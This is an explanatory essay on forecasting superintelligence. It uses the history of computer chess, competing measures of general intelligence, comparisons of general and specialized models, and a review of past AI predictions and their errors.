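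It was part of a larger claim, that the range of problems machines could handle would grow "in a visible future" to match the range of the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes an account by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck of why chess seemed a good place to start. The first AI researchers, they write, believed that a few great principles lie behind all intelligent behavior, and that one could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess. This evidence against the idea was available long before anyone built a strong chess program.

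Simon and Newell acknowledged that computing had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Chess is extremely well structured, so success at it would not have shown that computers could handle ill-structured problems.

The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw used rules of thumb to pick out promising moves, as a person does. If such selective play had been the only way to reach championship level, the winning program might have contained techniques useful elsewhere. But the program was weak. Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. Simon told the New York Times in 1996 that he had not foreseen that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with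 the best players. He still believed Deep Blue was thinking, because it also had a sophisticated way of evaluating positions and could discard useless moves.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, made a similar mistake. He argued that good players depend on a background awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness and thought a digital computer could not have. The mathematician Seymour Papert attacked this reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, calling Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess "nothing but muddle". Although Simon was far too optimistic about the date and Dreyfus too pessimistic about what was possible, both had assumed that a champion would need to choose moves roughly as humans do.

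McCarthy blamed the way researchers had used chess. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had defended the expensive computer time he spent on chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and reproduces quickly. McCarthy accepted the comparison, but complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. That work would have produced some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

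McCarthy named some techniques that the field had given up. Early programs ignored moves that looked unpromising, but they sometimes discarded good ones, and around 1969 programmers found that programs did better by examining every move. (McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did skip some moves deep in its search.) Programmers also abandoned a technique from a Soviet program, which could reject a move because it resembled one that had failed in a similar position. Speed helped programs win tournaments, and Ensmenger argues that the success of deep search drew attention away from methods with wider uses. Computer chess produced hundreds of papers but, in his judgment, few fundamental insights.

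McCarthy wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power, which he thought would force programmers to find better ideas. Programs did become far more efficient. In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second on an ordinary processor, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, and beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Kasparov has written that a chess app on a smartphone can now be stronger than Deep Blue. But Deep Fritz, though more efficient, still played only chess, so a limit on computing power would not necessarily have led to general techniques.

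### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus's more lasting objection was to the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the belief that AI research has been moving along a single path toward general intelligence, so every improvement in a program brings that goal nearer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon.

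Bar-Hillel had seen the problem in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in their first year and thought a working system was close, but they had solved the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five US agencies had spent about $16 million on this research by the mid-1960s. Any project that begins with its easier parts can give the same impression. A team that solves 80 of 100 known problems in a year may need another three months or another fifty years to solve the rest.

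Dreyfus found the same pattern in mathematics. After Herbert Gelernter's program had proved some theorems of school geometry, he wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

Another of Dreyfus's examples is closer to what later happened in chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to search selectively, proved 38 of 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. A program by the logician Hao Wang then proved all 52 in under five minutes without rules of thumb. A researcher who only counted theorems would have called Wang's program the bigger step toward human-like reasoning.

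In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) updates the argument. She lists four common fallacies about AI, the first of which is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its quiz-playing system, as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks people who make such claims overlook the obstacle of common sense.

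The objection is logically sound, because success in one domain does not by itself show that a method leads to general ability or how far away general ability is. But the method may still lead there, and Mitchell's examples had different outcomes. Deep Blue's design led to no general system, and IBM took the machine apart after the match. GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, used the same basic approach, training a very large network to predict text, and did well in many subjects within two years of her paper. A skeptic who treated every claimed first step as a fallacy would therefore have been wrong about language models.

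### Judging a milestone by its method

In the first game of the 1997 rematch, a fault in Deep Blue's program made it play a random legal move. Kasparov could not find a reason for the move and took it as a sign of superior intelligence. Even the best player in the world could not tell from the move alone how the machine had chosen it.

A forecaster needs to know how a system achieved its result as well as what the result was. A milestone can be informative about general AI if its method would also work on other tasks without much rebuilding. That depends mainly on how much knowledge of the task people put in by hand and how far the system relied on special properties of the task, such as having a perfect simulator. The best evidence that a method would work on other tasks is that it has already succeeded at one.

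By this test, TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that IBM's Gerald Tesauro developed around 1992, deserved more attention than it received. It learned by playing against itself, and its final version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. Canaan and colleagues report that an analyst quoted in Tesauro's paper called its method "smart", in contrast to "dumb" chess programs that merely calculate faster than people. Tesauro thought the method might also work for controlling robots or for financial trading, but he warned that having no simulator and little data might limit its success there. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program of 2017, later showed that such learning was not limited to one game by learning chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, though it still had a perfect simulator for each.

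The method a computer uses to win at chess can affect how strongly its victory counts as evidence that superintelligence is near. Suppose a forecaster in 1957 gives a 10% chance that superintelligence is near, and thinks a computer may become chess champion in one of two ways.

| How a computer becomes champion | Chance if superintelligence is near | Chance if it is not near |
|---|---|---|
| By a general method | 50% | 10% |
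| By a method special to chess | 30% | 30% |
| Either way | 80% | 40% |

If the forecaster learns only that a computer has become champion, that result is twice as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is not, and the estimate rises from 10% to about 18%. If the program turns out to use a method special to chess, the result is equally likely either way, and the estimate returns to 10%. If the method is general, the result is five times as likely if superintelligence is near, and the estimate rises to about 36%. These invented numbers illustrate how the same result can be strong evidence that superintelligence is near or no evidence, depending on the method.

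This test is different from asking whether a machine's inner workings look intelligent. Many commentators in 1997 said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), agreed that the machine was not really intelligent but thought this was a bad reason. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must eventually refer to small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single operation of a neuron shows intelligence. In his view, Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win at chess but could not recognize or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won.

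In the 1996 newspaper report, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that a program can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott drew the opposite lesson from almost the same comparison. An airplane truly flies although its wings stay still, he argued, and in the same way Deep Blue truly thinks about chess. A forecaster does not have to settle this dispute. Today's general-purpose models also run on enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and they differ from Deep Blue in how many tasks they can do. McDermott's own forecast also shows that understanding a technology is not enough to predict when it will reach a milestone. After the 1996 match, he told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

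Systems that learn for themselves can be harder to judge than Deep Blue, whose engineers knew what they had put into it. Mitchell describes how such systems may pick up shortcuts, statistical patterns in their training data that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. A model can then score well on a reading comprehension test without having much of the ability it is meant to measure. The model's training method may be general, but this score is not evidence of general ability, so a forecaster also needs results on unfamiliar tasks where the shortcuts would fail.

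Outsiders may have to wait for the information they need. IBM refused to give Kasparov the machine's logs during the rematch. McDermott wrote that handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. IBM published the logs later, and the engineers' full description of the machine is dated August 2001, more than four years after the rematch.

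## What makes a system general, and why this changes the forecast

A general system can do many kinds of work, but those kinds are hard to count. Researchers have measured generality as success across all possible tasks, as efficiency in learning new ones, and as a profile of human mental abilities. Deep Blue does badly on all three measures. How general later systems are depends on which measure is used, and so does how far AI has already come toward superintelligence.

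### Breadth of tasks

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a game of guessing how coins will land. Their formula adds up the agent's results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

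Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 12 bits, and the third was chess. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. A perfect chess machine that earned nothing elsewhere would score 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. A crude learner that earned 0.5 in the first environment, 0.4 in the second and nothing at chess would score 0.075, about 300 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, a real chess machine, below a simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed.

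The formula sets an upper limit on intelligence, because a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It is less useful for measuring how close anyone is to that limit. No program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Hutter admit they do not know how well people would score.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. A hospital is a very complex environment, so running one well would add almost nothing to the score, even though a superintelligence would have to be able to do it. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of limiting the sum to tasks people care about. That would make the measure more relevant, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

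AlphaZero's score depends on what one counts as the agent. The trained program that plays chess is nearly as narrow as Deep Blue, while the learning algorithm behind it can master several games and would score higher. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that one should compare AIXI with the method that trains a language model, not with the finished model. Even so, a finished language model can attempt any task that fits into text, which neither game program can do.

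### Efficiency in learning

A machine can be skilled without being good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

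In people, skill is good evidence of this efficiency. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it. Deep Blue acquired no new skills itself. Its skill came from its engineers, so by Chollet's definition the intelligence was theirs.

AlphaZero started with almost no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and made up for this by playing a huge number of games against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 specialized processors to generate these games and trained each network on about 2.9 billion examples. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours, but by then it had played far more chess than any person could in a lifetime. By Chollet's standard, it was a great improvement on Deep Blue but still a very inefficient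 learner.

For language models, the usual test is Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles that people find easy. He designed it to resist memorization and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC's second version scored 24%. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

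A high score does not show how efficiently a system reached it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the ARC benchmark, found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, success at ARC, like success at chess, could turn out to be impressive but less informative than people expected.

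### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests rely. A system that matched the adult on all ten would score 100%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
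|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Deep Blue and AlphaZero would both score about zero, because neither could understand a question. The profile therefore shows none of the progress between them. Someone who had tracked only this score would have seen almost no change for decades, then a gain of 30 points in two years.

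A total score can also hide a serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it could not apply what it learned one week to its work the next. Developers partly make up for this by giving models very long inputs, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that this workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every ability, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead of adding them would give zero.

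*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten mental faculties but compares a system with a sample of people on each one. A system could score above the median person on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten, but even the higher standard falls short of superintelligence.

### From one game to many subjects

Several changes led from Deep Blue to today's models, and each removed something that people had built in by hand.

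| System | Where the rules of the task come from | What one trained system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Engineers build them into the chips | Play chess |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Programmers supply a simulator | Play chess, shogi or Go, but only one of them |
| MuZero (2019) | The system learns to predict what matters | Play one board game or one video game |
| GPT-5 (2025) | The user describes the task in words | Work in many subjects |

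AlphaZero replaced Deep Blue's handmade scoring method with a neural network. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates the result of the game. A search program then explores the promising moves, and training adjusts the network to match the search's output and the results of practice games. This made the search much more selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

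Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. But the team trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) therefore class both AlphaZero and Deep Blue as narrow superintelligences, though they call Deep Blue the narrower of the two.

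*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which planned without being given the rules, unlike AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. MuZero learned to predict only what matters for planning: the reward, the best move and the likely final result. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

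Extra search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate in Atari. The program also needed about 20 billion frames of play for a single Atari game, which would take a person more than ten years of nonstop play. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not try it on games such as poker, in which players hide information from each other, and it was still far from being able to handle the work of a company or a research program.

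GPT-4 and its successors learned from text on many subjects, so a user can give them a new task just by describing it. Because the same network learned both mathematics and programming, what it learned about one can help with the other. AlphaZero used separate networks for chess and Go, so its Go network could not use anything the chess network had learned.

### General models against specialized ones

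If general models were always worse than specialized ones, building a superintelligence would presumably require a separate project for each domain. Programming contests are a good way to compare the two, because every entrant gets the same problems and a computer scores the answers.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The general model o1 had a rating of 1,673 on the contest site Codeforces, better than 89% of competitors. Engineers then gave it extra training in programming and designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked the groups. These changes raised the rating to 2,214.

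OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the special procedure. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, o3 scored 396 out of 600 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, while o1-ioi scored 213. A gold medal required about 360. During training, o3 had learned some of the tricks that engineers designed for o1-ioi, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

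The comparison shows that a new general model can beat an older specialized one, but it favors o3, which had much more training than o1-ioi. When the underlying model was the same, specialization helped a great deal, adding 541 points to o1's rating.

The same is true of later systems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) adapted a general Nvidia model to the 2026 Olympiad. It scored 535 out of 600 in an unofficial run, while the best human contestant scored 498. In tests on the 2025 problems, a small model with specialized training narrowly beat an unspecialized one that used about eighteen times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Both lost to GLM-5.2, a stronger general model, when each had a single attempt.

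Specialization therefore gives a temporary lead, and developers increasingly get that lead by adapting a general model. This matters for forecasting because an improvement in a general model now helps every specialized system built on it, whereas chess and translation programs once improved for mostly separate reasons.

Protein design is a harder case for general models, because specialized programs were already good at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing.

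Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, shows that the results also varied by target, with one target accounting for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one.

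General models did better in some of the computer tests. On a benchmark that asks for a protein built around a given structure, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but it beat a specialized program at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, 93% to 50%. Yet oaoage lists as a weakness predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the problem AlphaFold became famous for. Memorized answers may also have raised some benchmark scores.

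### The arithmetic of ten domains

Superintelligence requires success in virtually all domains, so its date depends on how progress in one domain is related to progress in the others. Suppose there are ten domains, and AI has a 50% chance of mastering each of them by 2035. If the domains are independent, the chance of mastering all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If AI will master either all of them or none, the chance is 50%. A forecaster with perfect estimates for every domain could therefore still be wrong about the probability of superintelligence by a factor of about 500.

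There are many possibilities in between. Suppose AI has one level of general capability in 2035, each of the ten domains has its own level of difficulty, and AI masters every domain whose difficulty is below its capability. Suppose the capability level and the ten difficulty levels are all drawn independently at random from the same range. AI still has a 50% chance of mastering any one domain. It masters all ten only if its capability is the highest of the eleven numbers, which has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%.

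| Number of domains | Independent | One capability, separate difficulties | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1% | 50% |

The number of domains in the definition matters a great deal in the first two cases and not at all in the last. Someone who assumes that abilities are independent can get almost any forecast by dividing human work into more or fewer domains.

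Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten requirements, including cheap robots and avoiding a disruptive war, gave them probabilities from 16% to 95%, and multiplied these. The requirements are not domains of ability, but multiplying probabilities across domains can lower a forecast in the same way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

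They reply that each probability assumes success in the earlier steps. This method is correct but hard to follow. In the example with one general capability, AI has a 50% chance of succeeding in the first domain. Success there suggests that its capability is high, so the chance rises to 67% in the second domain, 75% in the third and, after nine successes, 91% in the tenth. A forecaster who pictures today's AI when judging the tenth domain will use a figure that is much too low.

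### Whether abilities rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the statistical pattern the g factor, for general intelligence. If AI systems have something similar, their progress in different domains should be closely related.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. This is close to the example with ten domains, except that AI approaches mastery gradually.

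On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, one number accounted for 71% of the differences between models on average, and on those with more than 40, it accounted for 81%. The exceptions suggest some specialization by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

This is fairly strong evidence against treating domains as independent, but weaker evidence of a single underlying ability. The sample includes both old, small models and new, large ones, and a large new model will usually be better at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which AI systems' abilities were closely related to the compute used to train them. A forecaster needs to know whether the domains share an underlying ability or only the same inputs if more compute and better training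 stop working equally well in every domain. As long as those inputs improve everything, performance will rise in all the domains together.

Ho and colleagues could also include only abilities that someone had built a benchmark for, and most benchmarks use tasks with short, checkable answers. A common factor among scores on these tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would manage a company or choose a good research question. METR's tests suggest that models still lag on work that calls for judgment.

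AI's scores in different domains can also rise together and still reach the required level at very different times. If scores in two domains both rise by five points a year, one from 80 and the other from 30, they are perfectly correlated but reach 90 ten years apart. The common factor describes how scores rise together, but the date of superintelligence depends on when the last domain reaches the required level.

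Current models' abilities are uneven enough to affect forecasts. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because models exceed people in some domains long before they reach the human median in others. Abilities differ widely even within one field, as GPT-6.2's results with proteins show. Rates of progress in different domains are probably closer to moving together than to being independent. But a forecaster who averages over domains will still tend to expect superintelligence too early, because the average can be very high while a few necessary abilities are missing.

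### Moravec's paradox

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to which abilities AI will acquire last. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had been refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning was very recent. People find perception easy because the difficult part is unconscious.

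The history of AI mostly fits. A computer beat the world chess champion fifteen years before AlexNet made its breakthrough in recognizing objects in photographs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that robots still could not do some basic tasks after decades of effort. Hendrycks and colleagues used many tests that are simple for people, such as remembering the gist of a story, and the models of 2025 passed only about half of them.

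The amount of training data may be another explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models were strongest in areas with vast amounts of it, such as general knowledge and mathematics. People have written far more about mathematics than about how to tie a shoelace. If data determines the order in which models gain abilities, the last to arrive will be those that leave few records, however recently they evolved. Judgment about long projects would be one of them, so models' current weakness there fits this explanation better than Moravec's. GPT-5's gains in hearing and vision also suggest that old, instinctive abilities are not permanently out of reach.

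Both explanations imply that a forecaster should not rank the remaining domains by how hard people find them. A machine may prove a famous conjecture years before it can do something that any office worker does without thinking, even though the proof looks like one of the last steps before superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition, but if superintelligence has to include surgery and plumbing, its date may depend on progress in robotics, which has been much slower.

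### Superintelligence from many narrow services

All this assumes that a single system has to master every domain, which K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described AI development as the production of services, each of which does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. A large enough collection of them, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, could perform at a superhuman level in virtually all domains, though no single service would be general. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover tasks that nobody had prepared for.

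If Drexler is right, the sceptic is wrong to dismiss the record of narrow AI. Deep Blue and AlphaFold would be early members of the collection, and the time they took to build would help forecast how long the rest would take. Hsu's Deep Blue project took twelve years. If a thousand domains each needed a project of that length, a thousand teams could finish in twelve years, while a hundred teams would need 120. This estimate is crude, but better data on costs and staffing would improve it.

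The evidence for this view since 2019 is mixed. The main reply to Drexler is that developers found it cheaper to train one broad model than to build thousands of narrow ones, and that the broad model often performed better. For example, OpenAI's o3, a general model, made a carefully engineered service obsolete within a year. Broad models also avoid the problem of joining services together. Planning a factory requires weighing engineering, law and finance against each other, and separate services for each would need another system, competent in all three, to coordinate them.

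Another reply, based on Chollet's argument, is that a collection of services can handle a new task only if some part of it can learn the task or build a service for it. That part would have to be general in the sense that matters most to Chollet. If human engineers do this work, the collection grows at human speed. If AI does it, forecasters need to know how good AI is at AI research, and chess programs provide no evidence about that. Erler and Müller also question whether a world of separate narrow superintelligences would be stable, because general AI might soon follow.

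But Drexler's services view has not been refuted. GPT-6.2 relied on specialized models to get its proteins into the laboratory, and people often give large jobs to groups of AI agents with different roles. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence could consist of very diverse specialists and generalists that organize themselves through something like a market. Their definition of superintelligence already allows for collections, so the services view changes how it might be met but not the definition itself.

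Many of today's specialist systems are adapted general models, and Hsu's twelve years are probably the wrong figure to use for them. Ficek and colleagues developed their contest system using the 2025 Olympiad problems, and it outscored every human contestant in 2026.

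## What past AI forecasts and seventy years of attempts show

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date reached so far has passed without it. Many people conclude that experts always overhype AI and that we should discount today's forecasts. This argument uses earlier forecasters as the reference class for present ones, so it depends on what the earlier forecasters predicted and whether their errors were all in the same direction.

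### The early optimists

For his 2016 study, Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many well-known predictions to their original sources. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some predictions from that period were as bold as people remember. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published at least four forecasts.

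| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that could design a better one, setting off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

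Good's predicted date was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. His description of the machine had changed a little, but he had clearly become less optimistic.

Other famous quotations are less reliable. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem solving and work in rough surroundings. This defense is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people could keep it even if machines could do every job.

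The best-known quotation is much more doubtful. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. In the same article, Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months on its own, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

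Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest such remark Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy dates from 1977, after the early hopes had failed.

Not everyone believed the optimists at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was out of date. Minsky then offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He made this guess knowing how the forecasts had turned out, and he admits that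 he can't be sure.

The only early survey also found more cautious forecasts. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, correctly said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with ten later ones and finds that its median of 50 years was longer than most of theirs. Michie seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so the exact median means little. Still, judging the period by Minsky and Good makes its researchers seem more optimistic than they were.

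### The AI winters as evidence

People who make the overhype argument also commonly cite the AI winters. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or would be able to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led Britain to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities.

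Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. By then most researchers had stopped predicting that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades.

The AI boom of the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One, R1, checked orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet Muehlhauser's data contain only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. Senior researchers were wary of the boom. In 1984, while money was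 still coming in, Drew McDermott used the phrase "AI winter" on a panel to warn colleagues what would follow if they promised too much.

The collapse of the late 1980s shows that investors expected too much from narrow AI products. It is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them at the time. The claim that the field has repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed rests mostly on one wave of forecasts by one generation of researchers, which is too small a sample to give a reliable base rate.

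### A flawed study of dated predictions

The best-known attempt to test past forecasts systematically is a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance.

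Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

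Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

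Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual occupations. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the saying that AI is always twenty years away seems to fit AGI enthusiasts much better than ordinary AI researchers.

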